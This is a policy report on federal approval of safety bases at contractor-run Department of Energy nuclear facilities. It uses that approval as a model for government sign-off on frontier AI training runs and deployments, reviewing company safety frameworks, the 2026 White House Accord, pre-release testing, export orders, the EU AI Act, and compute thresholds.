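# Federal approval of safety bases at contractor-run nuclear facilities as a model for AGI deployment sign-off

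## Contractor-run nuclear facilities and the approval the government keeps

The United States Department of Energy maintains the country's nuclear weapons, oversees the national laboratories and cleans up waste from decades of weapons production. Private contractors do most of the daily work. A contractor can run a plutonium building for years with its own staff and procedures, but federal officials must approve the safety basis before it starts up a new hazardous nuclear facility or a major modification of an existing one. The safety basis is the documented analysis of what could go wrong at the facility, together with the controls that give reasonable assurance of safe operation.

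The arrangement is a possible model for a government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A company running such a program under contract would employ the engineers and hold most of the knowledge, while the government would want final approval over starting a much larger training run or deploying a finished model. The Energy Department, which Congress created in 1977, inherited this division of labor from the agencies that had run the nuclear program since the 1940s.

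### Owner, operator and regulator

Officials call such a site government-owned, contractor-operated. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an independent federal agency that advises the Energy Secretary but cannot give orders. Its *Recommendation 2004-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (2004) explains that, legally, the United States owns the facilities at the weapons sites, the Department of Energy carries out its programs there, and each facility is operated by a contractor the department chose as best suited to the work. The contractor employs the operators, the engineers and the analysts who write the safety documents.

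Federal nuclear safety rules place the main responsibility on the prime contractor, which contracts directly with the Department of Energy and must also ensure that its subcontractors and suppliers comply. Contractors asked for relief from this second duty for off-site work, perhaps through a dollar threshold. The department refused in *Nuclear Safety Management* (2001) because small or commercial purchases can also affect nuclear safety. If a pump supplier breaks the rules, both the supplier and the prime contractor that bought the pump are accountable. An AGI program would have a comparable chain, with cloud and data companies supplying a lead developer.

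The field office represents the department at a site, with a federal staff far smaller than the contractor's. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Environment, Safety, and Health*, an archived description of how the department's science laboratories divide safety duties, the site office manager is accountable for protecting workers, the public and the environment. The manager acts under authority delegated by headquarters, writes safety expectations into the contract and checks that the contractor meets them. Field offices usually review the safety basis, and the field office manager is usually the approval authority, the official with the delegated power to accept it. This official is a line manager, in the same chain of command as the officials who want the work done.

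The owner of a commercial power reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an agency with no stake in the plant's output. The Energy Department, by contrast, mostly regulates itself because of the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954. As the Safety Board reads them, the acts give the Secretary of Energy and the line officers below the Secretary a statutory duty to protect health and minimize danger to life and property. The same officials ran the program and were responsible for its safety, without a separate regulator.

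Congress has made exceptions to self-regulation. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999 gave the NRC authority over plants that make mixed plutonium-uranium fuel for commercial reactors, and the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain also required an NRC license. Launches of nuclear power systems into space follow a different process, in which the Office of the President approves the safety analysis. Self-regulation is therefore a legislative choice that Congress has reversed for particular facilities, and neither the physics nor the secrecy of the work requires it in every case.

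### No start before approval

The central provision is section 830.207 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *DOE approval of safety basis*. The first of its two paragraphs forbids a contractor to begin operating a new facility in hazard categories 1 to 3 (those with significant amounts of radioactive material), or a major modification to one, before the Department of Energy issues a safety evaluation report approving the safety basis. The second requires contractors at facilities already operating to keep working under the approved safety basis while an updated or amended one awaits approval.

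Several terms in the first paragraph are broader than they look. *Nuclear Safety Management* (2000), the Department of Energy notice that introduced the safety basis rules, counts an ordinary building as a new facility once someone begins to use it for hazardous amounts of radioactive material. It also counts the change from operating a plant to dismantling it as a new activity. It describes a major modification as one that substantially changes the existing safety basis, such as replacing a major safety system.

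A safety evaluation report is the department's written evaluation of the contractor's documents. It includes the reasons for approval and any conditions, which bind the contractor. An approval without reasons would not meet this definition, so checking for reasons is a first step in telling a real sign-off from a nominal one.

New construction also needs an earlier approval. The contractor prepares a preliminary documented safety analysis during design, and the department relies on it in deciding whether to authorize procurement, construction and preoperational testing. The department explained in 2001 that the purpose is for both sides to agree on the design while it can still change. If officials reviewed the facility only at the end, they would face a finished building and a large sunk cost. Trained models present the same problem, because most of the money is spent before anyone can test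 the result. This is one argument for requiring sign-off on scaling (starting a substantially larger training run) as well as on deployment.

Section 830.207 sets no deadline after which approval becomes automatic. While a review is pending, a new facility therefore stays shut, and an existing one keeps running within its old limits. Under a similar rule for AI, a model already in service would continue under its approved terms of use, and any wider use its developer had requested would wait for approval.

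Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the contractor first defines the work, identifies and analyzes its hazards, and assigns the facility a hazard category. It then writes the documented safety analysis, which describes the hazards, the possible accidents and the controls against them, and uses it to derive the technical safety requirements, which are binding limits on operation. Federal staff review these documents under the Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1104-2016* (2016). If satisfied, the official with approval authority approves the safety basis in a safety evaluation report. A readiness review then checks whether the people, equipment and procedures are ready, because the approved analysis only describes the plant on paper. Once the plant is running, the contractor may make changes that stay within the approved analysis, but it must seek federal approval for any change or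 discovery that falls outside it, which the rule calls an unreviewed safety question.

### From the 1988 act to the rule of 2001

The rule grew out of the Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988, which revised federal liability for nuclear accidents and exposed the department's contractors to penalties for breaking nuclear safety requirements. Until then the department had relied on internal orders, which bound a contractor through its contract, but penalties required firmer rules. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) quotes the department's 1991 explanation that it wanted to set basic requirements through formal rulemaking so that it could measure compliance at each facility.

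That took another decade. The department proposed Part 830 in December 1991, finished the enforcement procedures in 1993 and the quality assurance rules in 1994, and then reopened the rest for comment in 1995. In June 1999 the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, urged it to issue the remaining enforceable rules quickly. The department published the safety basis requirements as an interim final rule on October 10, 2000. More than 30 parties commented, most of them the department's contractors, and a final version with minor changes took effect on February 9, 2001.

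The 1988 act exempted seven named nonprofit contractors from civil fines, and the department had extended the exemption to all nonprofit educational institutions. This left a gap in enforcement, since universities were then among the department's most important laboratory operators. The General Accounting Office asked the department to drop its extension of the exemption.

According to the Safety Board, the Energy Department wrote the first draft of the safety basis rules in the mid-1990s with help from NRC experts, and modeled their format and contents on 10 CFR Part 50, the NRC's rules for licensing reactors. The contractor's analysis, the binding technical limits, the government's evaluation report and the procedure for later changes fit together much as they do for a commercial power plant. But the department could not copy the separation between applicant and regulator, so an official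 who refuses a safety basis delays the department's own project.

### Whether the law requires a federal signature

American procurement law uses the term "inherently governmental" for work that the government may not hand to contractors. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines it as any function "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. *Subpart 7.5* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, bars agencies from using contracts for these functions and lists twenty examples, including commanding military forces, awarding contracts and "the approval of Federal licensing actions and inspections".

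That text is being revised. Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, shows that the new version is simpler but has the same substance. In its *Class Deviation*, the Department of Defense told its contracting officers to use the new version from February 1, 2026, ahead of any permanent change. Proposed rules to make the change permanent followed in June 2026, and the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, gave July 23 as the deadline for comments. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026) also announced that the purchasing rules would be fully reviewed at least every four years. The ban on contracting out would then be reconsidered regularly, while the statutory definition would stay the same.

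For cases that no list covers, agencies turn to the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), usually cited as Policy Letter 11-01. It sets out two tests, and a function that meets either one is inherently governmental and must be performed by federal employees. A function meets the first test if it is by nature an exercise of sovereign power, such as arresting a person or representing the country abroad, however little judgment it involves. It meets the second, which concerns discretion, if it commits the government to one course of action among several, unless existing guidance already confines the choice to a specified range and agency officials keep meaningful oversight and, where necessary, final approval.

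None of these lists includes approval of a safety basis. The Department of Energy's *GC Guidance on Inherently Governmental Functions*, which its general counsel issued in January 2011, repeats the item on licensing but does not mention safety bases. The department's newer list, *Examples of Inherently Governmental Functions*, uses the revised wording and does not mention them either. The approval works much like a license, but Part 830 does not call it one.

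The discretion test shows more clearly that a contractor could not lawfully approve a safety basis. An approval authority can accept a safety basis, accept it with conditions or send it back, and the department's review standard guides that choice but does not dictate it. The safety evaluation report is itself the final approval, so if a contractor signed it, no federal official would later decide on the safety basis. The statutory definition also covers ultimate control over the use of federal property, which includes these facilities, so a contractor could not lawfully give the approval on that ground either.

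But the doctrine settles only who may make a governmental decision, not whether one must be made. If the department let contractors start new facilities on the basis of their own analysis, the procurement rules would not require it to approve that analysis first. Section 830.207, a rule the department wrote itself, requires that approval. The authority line in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Part 830* cites the Atomic Energy Act's general powers and the statutes that set up the department and its weapons agency, none of which prescribes a safety basis or a report approving one. The department can therefore loosen the requirement through another rulemaking. In August 2018 it proposed to stop approving the annual updates to safety analyses. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) records commenters' objection that the change would make it harder for the department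 to use its authority to protect health.

An outsider also could not easily enforce the doctrine. Policy Letter 11-01 states that it creates no right enforceable in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of Inherently Governmental* (2014) adds that even if a court ruled that a function was inherently governmental under a constitutional test, the ruling would not necessarily stop the executive branch from contracting it out.

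An AGI program would face both parts of this problem. Federal procurement law might well allow only a federal employee to sign off on deployment, particularly if the government owned the model, because deploying it would then be a use of federal property. That argument would be weaker if the contractor kept ownership. In either case, somebody would first have to make the sign-off mandatory, and a requirement in statute would be harder to relax under schedule pressure than one in a department's own regulations.

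The doctrine is more useful as a standard for judging whether an approval is genuine. Contractors may advise, analyze and recommend, and the purchasing rules even let them provide inspection services, so long as a federal official approves the result. But the Office of Federal Procurement Policy says a contractor's role must not be so extensive, or its product so close to the finished decision, that it would "effectively preempt" the official's judgment. To stay within that limit, an agency needs enough trained staff of its own to evaluate the work independently for as long as the contract lasts. The office also tells agencies to consider whether time constraints might restrict their power of final approval. A federal manager who signs a safety analysis that nobody on the agency's staff can understand, or had time to read, meets the formal requirement without exercising the independent judgment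 it is meant to ensure. This risk is greater for frontier AI because most of the people able to judge a safety argument work for the developers.

### What delegation leaves behind

In the Safety Board's view, the Secretary remains responsible for safety even when a field office manager signs for the department. "While this responsibility can be delegated, it is never ceded", the Board wrote of safety at the weapons sites in May 2004. Contractors answer to the department for the safety of their operations, and the department answers to the President, Congress and the public.

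The Safety Board was responding to a plan by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the weapons complex, to shift safety oversight from headquarters to field offices and contractors. The Board held eight public hearings on the plan and took testimony from the NRC, the Navy's reactor program and the board that had investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It remained unconvinced because headquarters had begun to shed safety experts before the field had built up equivalent skills. Field offices lacked depth in areas such as earthquake analysis and the prevention of accidental chain reactions. The Board also pointed to a fire in a glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material) at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, where a generic procedure had replaced one written for the specific hazards, for the sake of efficiency.

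Its remedy was to put conditions on delegation. Before delegating authority, the department should show that the receiving office had the technical capability and experience to use it. Every level of the department should be able to audit the work, and a central, technically competent authority should keep control of safety requirements and of waivers from them. In *Delegations of Authority on Defense Nuclear Safety Matters to Field Offices*, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham accepted the recommendation. He froze new delegations of this kind until the department had carried out the relevant parts of its response, unless he or his deputy approved an exception.

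The principle is the Safety Board's interpretation of the Atomic Energy Acts, and there is no penalty for violating it. Its effect depends on whether senior officials keep the means to check what others do in their name, which took years to settle. The Department of Energy's correspondence log shows that the Safety Board did not close the recommendation until May 1, 2014, and still required a further report and briefing on the department's ability to oversee safety. In 2020 the Safety Board quoted its own sentence again to oppose the proposal to end federal approval of annual updates.

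## Who decides on AI scaling and deployment now, and who would under published proposals

As of December 2026, the companies that build frontier AI models decide when to start a larger training run and when to release the result. No federal statute gives an official the power over a new model that a field office manager has over a new plutonium building. The government can still influence releases. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and a government request led OpenAI to delay another. But nobody outside the companies approves scaling or internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company that built it).

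Each leading developer writes, applies and can change its own safety framework, a policy that links tests for dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a model needs before release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A 2025 California law required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but let them decide what it contained. The nuclear equivalent would be a contractor that approved its own safety basis and could relax it if a competitor operated without comparable safeguards.

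Governments have added four arrangements to the companies' own policies, and only two of them bind a developer:

| Arrangement | Binding? | Before or after the act? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The company writes it and can amend it | Before release | Company leadership |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Continuous checks, with no approval step | The company, which hires its own auditor |
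| Federal testing under the June 2026 executive order | No | Before release | The company; the National Security Agency's director decides which models count |
| Export-control order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, on doubtful legal ground | After release | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Mainly after release | European Commission |

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. (The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX.) *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the President's preferred term for AI, so the accord's name does not refer to a threshold of capability.

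*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models that break into computer systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

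A company could satisfy all four of the Accord's layers without anyone outside it deciding whether a particular model should be trained or released. The auditor judges the controls, and the board committee oversees the people who run them. These layers resemble a nuclear contractor's own quality assurance and a consultant it hires, with no equivalent of federal approval. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, whereas the Energy Department writes the standards its contractors must follow.

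The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. However, the Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The September text had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. The deadline for the board review is less firm. The companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the end of January, according to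 the White House statement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

Stan points out that the auditors do not have to finish by any set date. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing an audit contract, then release a new model in January before the auditor had examined anything.

### Federal testing before release

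Government testing of unreleased models comes closer to a review before deployment. Since 2024, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Many other leading developers joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. All of these developers take part voluntarily.

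A month later the President ordered a program with a larger role for the security agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, gave several departments 60 days to design it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", early users whom the company and the government choose together. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

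The program differs from safety basis approval in what it covers and how it ends. The test concerns cyber capability, so a model that is dangerous for some other reason could escape designation. The access period counts back from a planned release, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without any review. No official has to approve the release when the 30 days end, whereas a nuclear contractor would have to keep waiting for approval.

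Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs. The signed order rejects that model. Its testing section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that limit applies only to the testing section, and a later clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

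The administration announced on August 3 that it had finished the testing framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

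Keeping the tests secret may be reasonable, since developers could train their models to a published benchmark and attackers could learn from it. It is harder to defend keeping the review procedure secret, because the Energy Department runs even classified weapons plants under public rules that specify what a contractor must submit and what a federal approval must contain. The AI framework has no published procedure that outsiders could use to check a review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". That warning also applies to tests that the public knows about only from announcements.

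### How the government held back models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, wherever they were. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone in response. An Amazon report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the order, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The government did not base the order on formal testing or an agreed threshold of danger.

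The order was binding, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that the department had the authority to issue it. The department relied on a rule that lets it confidentially notify a single company that it now needs a license to export something. Export law also treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who uses a model over the internet sends a question and receives an answer, without seeing the model's code or its weights, the numbers that training produces. In 2016 the department itself explained that potential access to a technology is not a release.

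The government could reply that a foreign rival might collect a huge number of answers and use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this too is a weak basis for treating model access as a release to foreigners. The rule on such releases excludes ordinary compiled software, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the original code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

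The order also gave Anthropic little guidance on how to satisfy the government. It cited a rule about military and intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China, but its restrictions applied to foreigners from every country. It did not specify which military or intelligence uses the models made possible.

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company had shown government officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and they asked for the limited start. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users. On July 8 the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center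 for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. OpenAI planned to launch the next day, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). General users therefore waited about two weeks, while the administration's testing framework was still unfinished.

Critics on the left and the right concluded that the voluntary program had become a licensing system. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article and the October analysis of the unpublished framework, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the program a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day OpenAI began its preview. The timing supports the critics, and OpenAI's statement confirms that the government asked for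 the delay, but neither shows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

This arrangement gives outsiders no way to review a decision. The Center for American Progress article identifies no public standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet, no official who approved it and no written reasons. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon designation, which makes its motives hard to judge. He warns that a president could use the same discretion to favor one company or to give a political party early access to a powerful model. The James Madison Institute had warned in May that any regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power.

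Requiring a named official to give written reasons, as the Energy Department's procedure does, would make favoritism easier to detect but could not prevent it, because an official can write technical reasons for a decision made on other grounds.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has a clearer legal power over models already on the market. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

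The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes a set amount of computing power, above which the law presumes that the model could cause large-scale harm. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks. Unlike a company opening a new nuclear facility, however, the provider does not need the regulator's approval before it starts training or releases the model, so the Commission must act if it wants to stop either.

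Like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and unlike the Energy Department, the Commission runs no program that depends on what it regulates. A government that funded its own AGI program would lose this independence unless it put a separate agency in charge of approval.

### Proposals for a legal power to stop a model

A general approval requirement in the United States would probably need an act of Congress. According to a June 2026 analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system by executive order without relying on an existing statute, and the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. The article names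 two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this approach.

A temporary power to restrict would not amount to a sign-off, because the developer could go ahead until officials noticed a danger and acted, possibly after people had come to depend on the model. The proposal's safeguards still matter for any approval system, partly because AI models raise a constitutional issue that plutonium buildings do not. If courts treated a model's software or output as speech protected by the First Amendment, a licensing law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal. An open-ended review like the Energy Department's might not meet those requirements. The problem would probably be smaller if the government owned the model.

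Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create an Energy Department program to evaluate AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, potentially including model weights and training data. Nobody could deploy such a system commercially without complying, and penalties would start at $1 million a day.

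As introduced, however, the bill requires developers to participate in the evaluation before deploying a model, but does not require the Energy Secretary to approve the release. A developer could therefore lawfully release a model despite alarming findings. The bill also does not require permission to train a model. It directs the department to develop options for longer-term oversight of superintelligent systems, including possible nationalization. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

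The Energy Department would bring relevant experience to evaluating advanced AI for safety, but it would also have an interest in the outcome. Its laboratories operate some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its weapons agency has worked with Anthropic to test whether models reveal dangerous nuclear information. A November 2025 executive order launched the Genesis Mission, under which the department is to build a computing platform, train scientific AI models and use AI agents in research. As a safety evaluator, it would be promoting and regulating the same technology, as it does at its nuclear sites.

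### Proposals for a government AGI program

Writers on a national AGI program have focused more on whether it should exist than on who would approve its individual steps. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development later in the decade. He suggested that its relationship with AI companies might resemble the Defense Department's with contractors such as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He wanted a government chain of command over superintelligence because he thought a company's chief executive should not control it alone. But he did not set out a procedure for officials to approve a training run or a deployment.

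Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson were more skeptical in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They weighed the effects of merging Western efforts on competition, security and the distribution of power, and judged that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. That concentration could weaken sign-off, because the officials who approve deployment in a single national project might answer to the same leaders who want the capability, and there would be no rival project to compare their judgment against. A separate approval agency would reduce that danger only if those leaders could not overrule it or replace its staff at will.

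The proposal with the most official standing came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Secretary would give the project's supplies top national priority. This suggests that contractors would largely run the program, but the recommendation does not cover who would approve scaling or deployment.

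Officials could fill that gap by writing an approval step into the contracts, as the Energy Department once did with its safety orders. But they could usually waive that step too, and they would have a reason to do so in a program whose stated purpose is to win a race.

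## Deciding which activities need approval before they start

An approval requirement needs a rule for deciding which activities it covers. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories by the harm an accident could do if no safeguard worked. AI laws mostly sort models by the computing power used to train them, while company policies sort models by what they can do in tests.

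### Hazard categories 1, 2 and 3

A category 1 facility could cause significant harm beyond the site boundary, a category 2 facility across the site, and a category 3 facility only close to the work. The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018), usually cited as DOE-STD-1027, gives a procedure for assigning facilities to these categories. Category 1 consists of large reactors, generally those producing at least 20 megawatts of heat, and any other facility that a senior program official designates.

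For most other facilities, the contractor compares the inventory of radioactive material with threshold quantities. The category 3 threshold is the amount whose release would give a dose of 10 rem to a person 30 meters away. (The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources.) The category 2 threshold is the amount that would give 1 rem to a person almost 300 meters away. Reaching category 2 takes far more material because the distance is much greater, even though the dose is lower. For cobalt-60, a common industrial source, the thresholds are 290 curies (a unit of radioactivity) for category 3 and 258,000 curies for category 2.

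Few buildings hold only one material, so the contractor divides the amount of each material by its threshold and adds the fractions. If the total is 1 or more, the facility is in that category. Suppose a contractor wants to store strontium-90 and cobalt-60 together:

| Material | Amount in the building | Category 3 threshold | Fraction of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strontium-90 | 15 curies | 26.5 curies | 0.57 |
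| Cobalt-60 | 145 curies | 290 curies | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 1.07 |

Each amount is below its own category 3 threshold, but as fractions of those thresholds, the amounts add up to enough to put the building in category 3, so it needs an approved safety basis. The same calculation with the category 2 thresholds gives a total of less than 0.001. If the inventory varies, the contractor must use the largest amount the building will hold.

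Plutonium and enriched uranium need a second check because they can sustain a chain reaction. A building with more than a set mass of such material is in category 2 unless the contractor shows that a chain reaction is impossible there. The contractor may rely on the material's chemistry and on limits on what enters the building, but not on safety equipment or procedures inside it. The federal rule, in FindLaw's copy, likewise defines a hazard without regard to the likelihood of an accident or any measures that would reduce its effects. A contractor therefore cannot avoid federal review of its safeguards by assuming that they work.

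Facilities below category 3 do not need a safety basis, although other worker-protection rules still apply. The rule also leaves out accelerators, X-ray machines, electron microscopes and the small radioactive sources that technicians use to check instruments.

After a fuller hazard analysis, the contractor may adjust a threshold to fit the material's actual form. The usual threshold for phosphorus-32, about 12 curies, is based on half of it escaping in an accident. If the material is solid or dissolved in water, the contractor may be able to assume that only 1 percent would escape. The threshold then rises to 600 curies, unless direct radiation from the material sets a lower limit. Federal officials must approve any downgrade that takes a facility below category 3.

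### The graded approach and major modifications

All three categories need federal approval, but some applications take more work than others. Under the rule's "graded approach", the contractor matches the depth of its analysis to the size of the hazard, the facility's stage of life and several other factors. A simple waste-packaging operation may need only a checklist of "what if" questions, while a chemical processing plant may need a systematic study of every way the process could go wrong. One of the other factors is the facility's "programmatic mission", which a hurried program could cite to justify a thinner analysis.

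For a facility that already has an approved safety basis, the need for approval depends mainly on whether a planned change is a major modification, meaning one that substantially changes that safety basis. The rule sets no minimum cost, size or quantity of material. Replacing a cheap valve could matter more than adding an expensive office wing if the safety analysis relied on the valve. The test's weakness is the word "substantially", which could let a contractor describe a large change as a small one. Smaller changes go through a separate process after startup.

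A similar test would suit AI models. Giving a model access to a company's payment system might take almost no extra training, yet it could invalidate a safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use) written for a model that only answered questions.

### How a threshold can weaken

The contractor in the storage example could avoid category 3 by putting the strontium in one building and the cobalt in another. The totals would then be 0.57 and 0.50, so neither building would need an approved safety basis. The Department of Energy allows this only if the buildings are physically separate, share no process piping or ventilation (with a narrow exception for exhaust stacks), and would respond independently to an accident. A fire in one must also not cause the other to fail. Splitting the inventory under these conditions reduces the hazard because a single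 fire could no longer release both materials. If the contractor instead wants to treat parts of one building as separate facilities on paper, it needs a formal analysis.

Changes to the thresholds themselves are harder to notice. In August 2018 the department proposed deleting the rule's table defining the categories by their consequences, and adding "or successor document" after the rule's reference to the 1992 version of the categorization standard. Together, these changes would have let the department change the criteria for each category by issuing a new standard, without a public rulemaking.

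In February 2020 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board objected that removing the definitions "fundamentally undermines important nuclear safety processes established in the rule". It asked the department to keep them and to require every contractor to use a single version of the standard. It also criticized the rule's existing instruction that contractors categorize facilities "consistent with" the standard. The Board considered "in accordance with" stricter, and said the looser phrase had already allowed the weapons agency to issue its own variant.

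Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette rejected both requests that June because the rulemaking was still under way. *DOE Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2020) argued that the table expressed only a general concept and that contractors had always had to use the standard's numerical method. It denied that the words "consistent with" let anyone depart from that method, and promised that the department would hold a new rulemaking before changing it.

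The Department of Energy (2020) compromised in its final rule of October 2020, deleting the table but dropping the words "or successor document". The rule now ranks the categories from highest to lowest potential consequence and refers to the 1992 standard for the criteria. It no longer describes how far the harm from each category could reach.

Three months later, the Safety Board sent the Secretary a staff review of the three categorization documents then in use. The weapons agency's version assumed that the lungs absorb some materials in a less harmful way. As a result, its category 2 threshold was about three times the 2018 standard's for cobalt-60 and more than twice the standard's for plutonium-239. Under that version, a facility could hold that much more of either material and still get the simpler analysis allowed in category 3.

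The staff also found that many category 3 thresholds had risen, apparently by mistake. The 1992 figures came from Environmental Protection Agency calculations that limited the dose to individual organs as well as to the whole body, but the text of the standard mentioned only the whole-body limit. Those who later recalculated the figures followed the text and left out the organ limit. For plutonium, which concentrates in bone, the organ limit is stricter.

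These findings support the Safety Board's complaint about loose wording, since the thresholds had changed while the rule still cited the 1992 standard. The practical effect is less clear. In the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021), Brouillette's successor, Jennifer Granholm, accepted a revised recommendation and agreed to further work on the standard, but would not commit to changing the rule. The department maintained that neither the Safety Board's data nor its own oversight showed that facilities had been placed in too low a category. It issued an implementation plan in June 2022. According to FindLaw, the rule still cited the 1992 standard in January 2025.

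Facilities classed just below category 3 have the least protection against such errors. The process for handling newly discovered hazards does not apply to them, and the contractor does not have to do the fuller analysis that might correct the first calculation. New information raised doubts about whether two liquid-waste facilities, at Hanford in Washington State and Los Alamos in New Mexico, belonged below category 3. According to the Safety Board's staff, both cases took longer to resolve because the standard gave no clear guidance.

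### Computing thresholds for AI

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for presumed systemic risk at 10^25 computing operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10^26 for its reporting requirement, but set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This separate threshold resembled the nuclear practice of giving each material its own.

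Computing power is the most practical trigger for sign-off on scaling. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and an official can check the estimate against records of chips and electricity.

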